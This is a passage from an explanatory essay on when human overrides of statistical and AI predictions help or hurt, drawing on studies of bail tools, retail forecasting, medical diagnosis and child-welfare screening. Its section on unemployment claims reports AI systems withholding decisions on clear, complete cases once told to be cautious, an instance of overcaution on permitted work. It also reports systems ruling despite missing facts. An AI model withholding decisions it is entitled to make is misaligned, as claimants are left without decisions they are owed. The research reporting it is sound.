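If the same fact keeps coming up, the agency should record it and add it to the model. Dawes and colleagues recommend this even for subjective impressions, such as how much an interviewer liked someone, because the data will then show whether the impression predicts anything. In one study they mention, a specialist who had examined patients in intensive care predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than doctors did.

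When *the inputs lie outside the range the model learned from*, the questions are different:

- Do the tool's instructions exclude such cases, as the Public Safety Assessment's do for people charged while already in prison?
- How many past cases had similar values, or a similar combination of values? A combination can be new even when each value is common.
- Is there a reason to expect the outcome to depend on the inputs differently here? If the oldest person in the data was 90, a 91-year-old is technically out of range but probably not an exception.
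- What will replace the prediction? Recht notes that if new people's outcomes are completely unlike past experience, the clinician and the actuary are both stuck.

If a tool's number is unreliable because the case is unfamiliar, the judge's own estimate may be unreliable too, since she may never have seen such a case either. She could use the rate for a broader group, look for more facts, or make a decision she can reverse later.

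If the link between inputs and outcomes may have changed, someone has to compare recent predictions with what happened. If a tool gave each of 200 recent defendants a 35% chance of missing court, about 70 should have missed it, though anything from 57 to 83 would be within normal random variation. If only 40 did, the tool is overstating the risk for that group.

An analyst can also test for a change at a particular date, such as the opening of a support service. Dawes and colleagues suggest adding a variable that marks whether each case came before or after the date, and letting it alter the weight of every other input. If this clearly improves the predictions, the link between the inputs and the outcome has probably changed. They advise caution about how far to adjust the weights. In a study of 82 law schools, Donald Rubin estimated how best to combine grades and test scores at each school,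 then moved each school's weights part of the way towards the average for all the schools. The adjusted weights generally predicted new students' results better than either the school's own weights from the previous year or the average weights.

A case can also belong in more than one of these groups. *When Shift Happens* (2025) shows how a change in one unrecorded factor can simultaneously alter the mix of inputs, the mix of outcomes and the link between the two. If a town's largest employer closes, for example, the court may see different defendants, and those who resemble earlier defendants on paper may behave differently.

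### What distance from past data can reveal

A reviewer can ask these questions only about cases that catch her attention, while software can screen every case. The most direct way is to measure how far a new case lies from past ones. A common measure, Mahalanobis distance, counts a gap as larger when past cases varied less in that direction. A 20-point difference therefore matters more for an input that usually varies by 5 points than for one that usually varies by 50.

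With neural networks, developers often apply the measure to the features that the model has learned to compute from an image or text. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* how this can fail. They trained a model to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was .537, close to the .5 expected from guessing. Training had not required the model to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that separate them.

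Checking for low model confidence is another common way to spot unfamiliar cases, but it can flag familiar cases that are merely ambiguous and miss unfamiliar ones where the model's confidence is high. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

In tables of personal data, which are closer to what courts and lenders use, a detector can also pick up that the data has changed without showing whether the change matters. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared 16 detectors on 14 changes in data, including health, income and credit records. They called a change harmful if it reduced the model's accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. A detector based on distance to the nearest past cases caught six of the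 seven harmful changes at least 95% of the time, but it also raised the alarm almost every time on five of the seven harmless ones.

Their own detector did better. It briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict the model's original predictions on a new batch of cases, while staying accurate on older cases with known outcomes. If the retrained model can easily do both, the new batch is probably unlike the old cases. The better of two versions detected six of the seven harmful changes at least 99% of the time, and the seventh 71% of the time. It raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the harmless changes, but nearly always raised a false alarm on two others. It also checks cases in batches of 128, so a judge can't tell from an alarm whether the defendant in front of her is an exception.

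Researchers often set detectors to flag 5% of familiar cases. In the earlier example, where 1% of cases are exceptions and the formula is right in 90% of routine cases, reversing every flagged prediction would add about 30 errors per 1,000 cases, even if the detector caught every exception. A flag is a good reason to review a case, but the reviewer still needs evidence that it is an exception before reversing the prediction.

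### When several models agree

A second approach is to train several models and treat differences between their predictions as a warning. The predictions should be similar where past cases are plentiful but may differ where there are few or none.

Comparing the estimates of several models can reveal invalid ones to some extent. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate users in different countries. Disagreement between the models separated invalid estimates of differences between groups from valid ones with an AUC of .86. However, 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all the models, and comparing models can't reveal an error that they all make.

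Other studies of language models have found the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one large set of models, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict when both models were wrong. The tendency was stronger among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

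Checking for contradictions has a similar limit. If a model outputs both a claim and its opposite, one of them must be wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models can share an error that is internally consistent, so there is no contradiction to find. Although disagreement is useful evidence that something is wrong, agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that a case is routine.

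### A guarantee that depends on familiar cases

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one, and is designed so that the list contains the right answer a set share of the time. The developer sets aside some past cases with known outcomes and records the probability that the model gave to the correct answer in each. Suppose it was at least 20% in 90% of these cases. For a new patient, the system then lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 20%. The list will contain the right diagnosis about 90% of the time, as long as new patients are like the ones the developer set aside. A doctor can take a list with several diagnoses, or none, as a sign that the model's prediction is uncertain.

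The condition about similar patients does not hold in an unfamiliar case. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect kidney disease in patients from a hospital in India, then applied them to 97 patients in Boston. The models' lists of possible answers were meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. They did so 80% to 98% of the time for the Indian test patients, but only 21% to 25% of the time in Boston. One model gave a single answer for every Boston patient and was correct for about 24% of them.

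This was a deliberately severe test on a small sample. Kidney disease was much less common in the Boston group, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing there, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. Filling gaps this way is common, though, and it can make a patient look more ordinary than he is. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can fail even when only the mix of diagnoses changes, because it holds on average and not for each diagnosis.

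The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much damage it will do. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of lists containing the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard detectors found a change in all eight, but the strength of their signals barely predicted which tasks would fail. How heavily a model relied on a single input was a better predictor, although two of the five models that relied most on one input held up better than this measure suggested. A reviewer could ask which input matters most to a prediction and whether that input still means what it used to.

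### Facts that nobody entered

None of these methods can detect a decisive fact that the inputs don't reflect. If two defendants have identical files but one is in hospital, both are the same distance from past cases, each model in a group makes the same prediction for both, and conformal prediction gives both the same list.

The relationship between the inputs and the outcome can also change while the inputs look exactly as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example. A court may wait months or years for the outcomes that would reveal such a change.

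Software can do more when someone has written down which facts a decision requires. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to create unemployment claims, some of which lacked a fact that the law requires. Four leading AI systems had the relevant statutes and official guidance, but they averaged only 15% accuracy on the incomplete claims, usually because they ruled when they should have asked for more information. When they were told more firmly to hold back, they also withheld decisions on clear cases.

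The researchers then made the systems list each legal requirement, check whether the claim contained facts supporting it, and decide only if nothing was missing. Accuracy across complete and incomplete claims reached 89%. Having a separate step that stops the system from deciding when facts are missing seems to matter. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models sometimes identified that a question lacked necessary information but answered it anyway. Leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions.

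A list of requirements can reveal that nobody has asked why a claimant was dismissed, but it won't prompt anyone to ask whether a defendant is in hospital unless its author thought of that. The court depends on people who speak to the defendant for facts nobody anticipated, and it can test whether those people add anything. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes sorting cases into groups that the available models can't usefully divide, then checking whether a person's predictions track the outcomes within each group. If the defendants a judge calls safe appear in court more often than others in the same group, she has information that the models lack. The test needs many cases, so it is better at revealing a general skill than at confirming one rare fact, such as a defendant being in hospital, which the judge could better check by calling the ward.

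## How overrides in unfamiliar cases have turned out

Few studies of overrides, including those in probation, separate unfamiliar cases from routine ones. Retail offers clearer evidence because retailers know how long they have sold each product, so researchers can compare overrides for new products with overrides for old ones. Sales figures also show fairly quickly whether an override helped.

### New car parts and old ones

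Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose software forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales. It then recommended taking the parts that were doing badly off the shelves. The company's buyers, known as merchants, could override it and keep a part in stock. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), they did so more than half the time. To test the overrides, the retailer ran a year-long trial covering more than 30,000 parts, following the overrides in most stores and ignoring them in a random selection of others.

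The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for growth-stage products, which had only recently come onto the market, and lowered it for mature and declining ones. The university puts the gain at more than 23%. The losses still outweighed the gains, as expected from the break-even rule in the previous section, because the vast majority of the retailer's parts were mature or declining.

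A new part is unfamiliar to the software because it has almost no sales history, but merchants may already know something about how it is selling. While a car is under warranty, dealerships handle its replacement parts and buy them directly from manufacturers such as Bosch, so the manufacturers see early demand for a part before independent shops do. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers talked about this early demand all the time. Once a part has been on sale for years, its sales history probably contains most of what a supplier could add.

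This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Merchants could override the software only by keeping parts it had marked for removal. A fixed rule against removing new parts might have produced much of the same gain without any information from suppliers. The explanation would be more convincing if merchants also improved the software's forecasts for new parts when they were free to raise or lower them.

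### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) ran an experiment of this kind at a spare-parts chain, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. Merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used for each part. For a random group of parts, the algorithm used the original forecast instead. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average. Their web appendix gives the details behind that average, and the table compares the two experiments.

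| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The decision to remove a part | The sales forecast behind the stocking decision |
| Products | Parts flagged for removal, mostly mature or declining | 17,476 parts, of which 521 were growth-stage |
| Overall effect on profitability | 5.77% lower | 4.92% higher |
| Effect for new parts | Higher profit | Higher profit and much smaller forecast errors |
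| Effect for older parts | Lower profit | Higher profit on high-margin parts only |

Merchants did the overriding in both experiments, so a difference in job is unlikely to explain the opposite results. What the merchants could change may matter more, because keeping a part against the software's advice replaces its whole decision, while correcting a forecast changes one figure the merchant may know better and leaves the rest of the calculation to the algorithm. The products also differed. The 2020 experiment covered only parts the software had picked for removal, but the 2025 experiment involved adding parts to stores as well as removing them. The two results therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the form of the override.

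The studies do agree that merchants' changes improved the forecasts for new parts. In the 2025 experiment, the average squared error for new (growth-stage) parts was 5.98 with the original forecasts and 2.35 with the merchants' changes. For established parts it was 2.26 and 2.25, although merchants had changed about 80% of those forecasts. The estimate for new parts is imprecise because there were so few, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

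The appendix also sets out why private information doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Let *e* be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus the true demand, and let *c* be the merchant's change. The error after the change is *e* + *c*, and its variance is

var(*e* + *c*) = var(*e*) + var(*c*) + 2 · cov(*e*, *c*)

The changes add their own variance, var(*c*), so the total falls only if they offset the algorithm's errors enough that cov(*e*, *c*) is below −½ · var(*c*). If a forecast is 10 units too high, for example, a merchant who cuts it by 15 reduces the size of the error to 5, but a cut of 25 increases it to 15.

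In the experiment, var(*c*) was about 2,361 and cov(*e*, *c*) was about −2,065. Dividing the covariance by the variance shows that, for each unit by which merchants changed a forecast, the algorithm had on average been wrong by about 0.87 units in the direction they were correcting. That is well above the break-even figure of 0.5. Their changes averaged only 0.32 units once increases and decreases cancelled out, so they are unlikely to have been following a fixed rule of raising or lowering every forecast.

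Unfamiliarity explains only part of the gain, because merchants also raised profits on established parts with high margins, though not on those with low margins. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked all the parts by their gross margin in the previous year, the top 30% accounted for slightly more than the entire benefit of the merchants' changes, because the changes reduced profits on several groups of low-margin parts. Merchants may have worked harder on valuable parts, or asked suppliers about them more often. The gains on established high-margin parts are an exception to the generally poor record of routine overrides, and merchants had a strong reason to take care with those parts.

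### Is a large change a sign of a real reason?

A retailer can identify unfamiliar cases by looking up how old a product is, but many organisations have no such label. Research on demand planning suggests that the size of the override could serve instead. Demand planners forecast how much of each product a company will sell. Their software usually projects past sales forward, so it does not account for a promotion planned for next month. A planner who knows about the promotion has good reason to change the forecast.

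*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with the companies' later sales. Planners' changes to the forecasts improved average accuracy at three of the four. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

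*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that at the three companies that gained, all manufacturers, the planners' changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction. If the planners had made only their downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

Fildes and Goodwin think that large changes do better than small ones because planners are likely to want reliable information before making them. A planner who makes a large change and is wrong may have to explain it to senior managers. A small change may be a hedge based on a rumour, or a way for the planner to show that she is doing her job.

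But the size of a change is an imperfect sign that the planner had a real reason for it. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on the same companies, reports that the manufacturers' upward changes averaged 57.5% of the original forecast and their downward changes 21.7%. The upward changes did worse despite being larger. Part of the difference in size arises because a forecast can't fall by more than 100% but can rise without limit. However, the median upward change was also larger, at 20.2% compared with 13.8%. Optimism can produce a large change as easily as information can, especially when the sales team is enthusiastic about a promotion. And if planners learn that managers trust large changes, they can make theirs larger without having any more information.

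Later evidence gives less reason to think that planners were using real information. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward changes again did worse than downward ones, which usually helped, particularly when they were large. However, the study found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

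Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, mention one such prompt, a large error in the previous forecast. Such an error sometimes reflects a change in the market, but sales also vary at random, so a single error is weak evidence of a change. A planner who sees that last month's forecast was far too low may still feel that the market has changed. If she raises this month's forecast because of that error alone, she is making a routine override that feels like a novelty override.

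A poor score can also have a different cause. At the fourth company, a retailer, planners' upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is a higher number than the most likely sales. The planners still called their figures "forecasts", and they had never worked out what risk of running out the company should accept.

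### Whether people notice when a model fails

A merchant knows that a part is new, and a planner knows that a promotion is coming, but when a model malfunctions, the person using it may have only its answers to judge by. Early medical research on such cases was discouraging. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced doctors reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

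*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reported more encouraging results from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer model gives them a risk score for each report, and they also have other evidence, such as what the caller told them. Because of a technical fault, the system showed the wrong score for some reports. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This doesn't mean that they caught most of the wrong scores or realised that the system had a fault.

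Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people would notice a fault as it got worse. Their 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI system's verdict on each. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but had set its verdicts to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

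Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every verdict the system gave was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so on average participants went along with a wrong verdict about 42% of the time. They did better than the failing system would have done alone, but worse than people working without its help. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

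Many people recommend that doctors form their own view before they see a computer's answer, so that it can't influence them from the start. Half of the participants had to do this and could then revise their answer, but it did not help. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the computer's answer first. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so a gap of that size in one block could be due to chance. The trial is stronger evidence that the method failed to protect people than that it made them less accurate.

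Among participants who judged before seeing the system's verdict, first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the trial. But participants became less confident in those answers, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants responded to disagreement with the system by doubting themselves instead of it. The claim of 96% accuracy may have encouraged this.

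Participants in the trial had no patient to examine and no other test results, which would have given them more grounds to reject a wrong verdict. Doctors in a clinic might therefore catch more errors. They might also catch fewer, because they are often tired or rushed and real faults may be subtler than a system that is wrong every time.

### What separates the successes from the failures

A person can improve on the model in an unfamiliar case only if she has information that it lacks. Merchants could ask suppliers about a new part. Participants in the heart-sound trial had little beyond the recording, and when they disagreed with the system they could not find out which answer was right. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary from the accounting bodies behind the research, describes a study of stocking decisions at a large American car-parts retailer. The value of overrides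 there depended greatly on whether analysts could obtain varied information that the model could not capture. Analysts who specialised in stocking decisions did worse than those with broader roles, perhaps because they heard less from other parts of the business.

In experiments that Fildes and colleagues reviewed in 2006, people who knew about a coming event usually improved the forecast when their information was reliable and the event's effect was large compared with ordinary variation. People without extra information often changed the forecast anyway. In one experiment, they kept doing so even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

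People who have good information in some cases still override in others. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, in FM magazine, gives the researchers' own account of the stocking study. Managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. Their judgment added value for new products and for products with volatile demand, but they did not focus their overrides much on those cases. The odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. In 38% of all decisions, managers overrode the model when they probably should not have, which implies that only about one override in five was justified.

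Pressure from other people can also make an override worse. Some of the retailer's stores belonged to independent owners, who worried about cash and saw the model as a way to sell them more stock. When managers overrode the model, they reduced stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, where they often left out parts that would probably have sold. Demand planners face the opposite pressure from optimistic sales teams. They have to resist that optimism to lower a forecast, which may be one reason downward changes have the better record.

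A company can reduce these problems by asking people only for the part of the decision they know about. George Mason University describes how the retailer in the 2020 experiment could have merchants choose which products to sell, using what they learn from suppliers, while the algorithm distributes the stock among stores. The merchants would have far fewer choices to make and more time to talk to suppliers about the new parts.

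## Check whether the disagreement is about goals

The car-parts retailers and their merchants all wanted profit, so they could judge an override by whether it raised profit. Courts and welfare agencies often have no such agreed goal. When a judge accepts a bail tool's prediction but rejects its recommendation, you can use some arithmetic to work out what the disagreement is about.

### The costs behind a threshold

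Let *p* be the predicted chance that a defendant misses court. Let *c_d* be the cost of detaining someone who would have appeared, and *c_m* the cost of releasing someone who does not. If the court detains the defendant, the chance that this is a mistake is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) · *c_d*. If it releases him, the expected cost is *p* · *c_m*. Detention is the cheaper choice when *p* · *c_m* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *c_d*, which means when

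*p* > *c_d* / (*c_d* + *c_m*)

A 30% line implies that *c_d* and *c_m* are in the ratio 3 to 7. Whoever drew it has judged, perhaps without realising it, that releasing someone who misses court is a little over twice as bad as jailing someone who would have come. For the defendant with a 35% risk, the expected harm is 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 from detention and 0.35 × 7 = 2.45 from release, so the tool recommends jail. A judge who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has a 50% line, so she releases him without disputing the 35%.

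The formula also assumes that jail does no harm to a defendant who would have missed court. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Those days harmed him equally whether or not he would have come to court. If jailing anyone counts as a harm of 3, and releasing someone who misses court still counts as a harm of 7, the court should detain only when 7*p* is greater than 3. The threshold rises to about 43%, so the man with a 35% risk goes free. Two people can agree on the prediction and on both values but disagree about the recommendation, because they disagree about whose time in jail counts as a harm.

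### How much the recommendation itself matters

Judges usually receive a prediction and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one influences them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions made between 2011 and 2013 in Kentucky, where predictions were introduced before recommendations. Court staff scored each defendant from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, and judges could still set bail if they gave a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

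With the recommendation, release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 31% by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges already had the risk level, so the recommendation seems to have done more than provide information about risk.

Some of the rise could still have come from the prediction, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with only misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed a label to know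 that these defendants were low risk.

Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame judges expected for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people can see the mistake, but they can't tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Once the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame. The results fit this explanation, but judges may also have deferred to the legislature's view of how bad each kind of mistake is, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. If blame matters, where some judges draw the line depends partly on the risk to their own careers, and a court has little reason to respect an override made on that basis.

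The legislature's cutoff was a policy choice. The law recommended release for scores below 14, which covered about 90% of cases. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Many judges evidently disagreed with the change, since they kept setting money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

### A different line applies to everyone

A judge whose line is 50% disagrees with a tool whose line is 30% about every defendant between 30% and 50%, and about nobody else. We can test whether she objects to the line by checking whether her decisions fit this pattern. If she releases one man at 35% and jails another at 35%, something else must distinguish them. That could still be a value. A judge who cares about lost jobs may have a higher line for employed defendants, but then she should apply it to all of them.

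An override that reflects a real difference in values will recur, so it usually belongs in the rule. Suppose 200 defendants a year fall between the two lines, with an average risk of 38%. If the court releases them all, about 76 will miss court. If it jails them all, it will jail about 124 who would have appeared. If a missed hearing counts as 7 and jailing someone who would have appeared counts as 3, releasing them all is worse, at 532 against 372. If the two errors count equally, jailing them all is worse, at 124 against 76. The judges can then debate whether keeping those 124 people out of jail justifies 76 missed hearings. If they agree that it does, they can move the line, and nobody will need to override it. Courts that use the Public Safety Assessment can make such changes in their local tables.

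If each judge privately decides where to draw the line on bail, a defendant's freedom depends on who hears his case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a short series of yes-or-no questions, about things such as age and earlier warrants, that would reproduce the decisions. For 17 of the 21, they found a series that matched at least about 85% of the decisions. That figure overstates how regular the magistrates were, because the researchers had already removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of their best models could explain.

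The magistrates' rules also differed. Each magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. For one pair, the models of their decisions predicted opposite decisions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. We can't tell from the decisions alone whether those two magistrates disagreed about risk or about mercy. Either way, the disagreement is about a whole group, so the court could settle it with a rule.

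Child-welfare agencies may have the same problem. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior hotline staff were far more likely than junior staff to investigate a family, even when the risk score and other recorded facts were the same. Senior staff may have a lower threshold for investigating, or they may notice things that aren't in the record.

### Exceptions that no rule foresees

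One old argument against putting every value into a rule is Aristotle's point in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, so cases will arise that the lawmaker would have treated differently if he had thought of them. Aristotle called correcting the law in such cases "equity". Clemency rests on a similar idea, since a governor can free a dying prisoner without promising to free everyone who is ill.

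Suppose a judge releases a defendant with a 60% risk because his daughter has days to live. The judge is then committed to releasing the next defendant in the same position, but not everyone with a risk of up to 60%. If such cases keep arising, the court can add them to the rule. Until then, the judge needs the power to make exceptions, because it would be foolish to refuse him just because nobody had written a rule about dying children.

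It is hard to say how often judges use discretion in this way. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of the decisions that their models could not explain. All of them involved an error on a form, information from outside the county, or details of the case that were missing from the data. For example, two family assault cases looked similar in the data, but the magistrate released a man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and required cash bail from one who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. Some of these details may have called for equity in Aristotle's sense, but a court could record the severity of an assault and write a rule about it.

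The main objection to leaving exceptions to individual judges is that some people get them more often than others. Recent evidence on this comes from New York City, where staff interview defendants before their first court appearance and use a tool to score how likely they are to attend every hearing. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The table shows how often the tool recommended release without conditions, and how often judges followed that recommendation.

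| Most serious charge | Tool recommended release | Judges followed that recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |

In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release about equally often for Black, Hispanic and white defendants. When it did, judges released 26% of Black defendants without conditions, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. For nonviolent felonies, judges followed 72% of release recommendations in the Bronx but about 40% in Manhattan. The data don't show whether judges had looked at the recommendation, so some of these decisions may not have been deliberate overrides.

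### Hunches presented as values

A New York judge could defend such decisions by saying that she is just stricter than the tool. If so, her record should show that she treats people with the same score alike, whatever their race or address.

In the city's records, however, judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation for people who had no current address, an earlier warrant or a recent conviction, although the score already accounts for housing and criminal record. This resembles the double counting by probation officers, and it is a routine override even if the judge describes it as caution. A court can test the judges' reasoning by checking whether, among released defendants with the same score, those without an address miss court more often. If they don't, judges who held people for lacking an address were wrong about the risk.

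The same comparison can reveal prejudice. If two groups with the same scores attend court equally often, but a judge releases one group less often, neither the risk nor a general preference for strictness explains her decisions. Goh and colleagues found a gap of nine percentage points between Black and white defendants in violent felony cases, after allowing for differences in charges, criminal record and housing. They caution that this does not prove overt bias, because judges may have relied on other facts correlated with race. But they cite research finding no link between race and court attendance in New York, so a belief that Black defendants are less likely to return would be a mistaken prediction.

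### Values a judge has no authority to apply

A judge can hold a sincere and consistent value that the law does not let her act on. In New York, for example, judges must base bail decisions on what is needed to ensure that the defendant returns to court. They may not set bail because they think someone is dangerous.

Judges were nevertheless 52 percentage points less likely to follow a release recommendation for a violent felony than for a misdemeanour, with other differences held equal. Concern about attendance does not explain this well, because people charged with violent felonies are, if anything, more likely than others to return to court. Of those whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 92% attended every hearing. Judges may have released the most reliable people, so the rate might have been lower among those they did not release.

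The threshold formula shows how extreme a judge's values would have to be to justify some of these decisions. Among released defendants with the top score, 96% attended every hearing. At a 4% risk of a missed hearing, detention makes sense only if releasing someone who misses court is more than 24 times as bad as jailing someone who would have come. Judges released only 39% of top-scoring defendants without conditions when the charge was a violent felony. Some of the rest received supervised release, which is easier to justify because it does less harm than jail. For those who faced bail or jail, concern about public safety or punishment is a more plausible explanation than such an extreme view of missed hearings.

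An unauthorised value appears in the record as a series of overrides that correlate with a fact the law excludes, even among people with the best scores. New York's law is open to some argument, because it also lists factors that judges must consider, and since 2022 these have included whether the alleged offence caused serious harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold than others, and the New York tool's designers already took seriousness into account by requiring a better score for release when the charge is a violent felony. A judge who is stricter still because the charge is violent may be counting its seriousness twice.

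She may also be right about the danger. Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Reduces Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the research group behind the New York City study also found higher reoffending in a high-risk group, and noted that this finding "collides with the statute's non-risk-based structure". That is a reason to ask the legislature to change the law, but a judge who acts on it in individual cases is changing the law herself.

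### Goals that the prediction leaves out

The outcome a tool predicts may also leave out a legitimate goal. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this "omitted-payoff bias" in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. If two defendants each have a 35% risk of missing court, one because he oversleeps and the other because he may go after a witness, a cutoff based on that score treats them alike wherever it is set. A judge who wants to prevent violence needs a separate prediction of violence, and her overrides should follow that prediction if violence is really her reason.

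Judges can also excuse their decisions by citing goals that an algorithm omits. As Manchanda and colleagues report, Kleinberg's team calculated that an algorithm could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The team found that the algorithm could also improve on the judges' results for violent crime and racial fairness, so judges could not defend their decisions by saying it ignored those goals. The judges might still have been pursuing some goal that nobody had measured.

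The Allegheny County child welfare hotline is a clearer case of different goals. Its tool predicts whether, within two years, someone will report a child again or the county will place the child in foster care. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 hotline staff. The staff also cared about whether the child was safe now. In one case, the family had the highest possible score, but the child was already in custody. The caseworker did not want to investigate because, even if the prediction was right, an investigation would achieve nothing.

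Staff departed from the tool in ways that reduced racial disparities. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) recalculates the results using better data that the county later supplied. If the county had investigated every child the tool labelled high risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who used the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

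The comparison is with a policy that the county never adopted. The gap was 7.8 points before the county began using the tool, so it hardly changed. Staff also investigated fewer children than the tool alone would have, which may account for some of the difference. The original finding was that the tool was slightly more accurate than staff, but the new data showed the reverse, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

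Most of the staff were not trying to narrow the gap. One supervisor called the narrowing "not the intention, just the outcome". Some said they departed from the tool because it ignored the allegation itself, so staff had information it didn't use. Others thought it scored families who relied on public services too high, which is a claim about its accuracy. Five caseworkers said they made allowances for racial bias in who gets reported.

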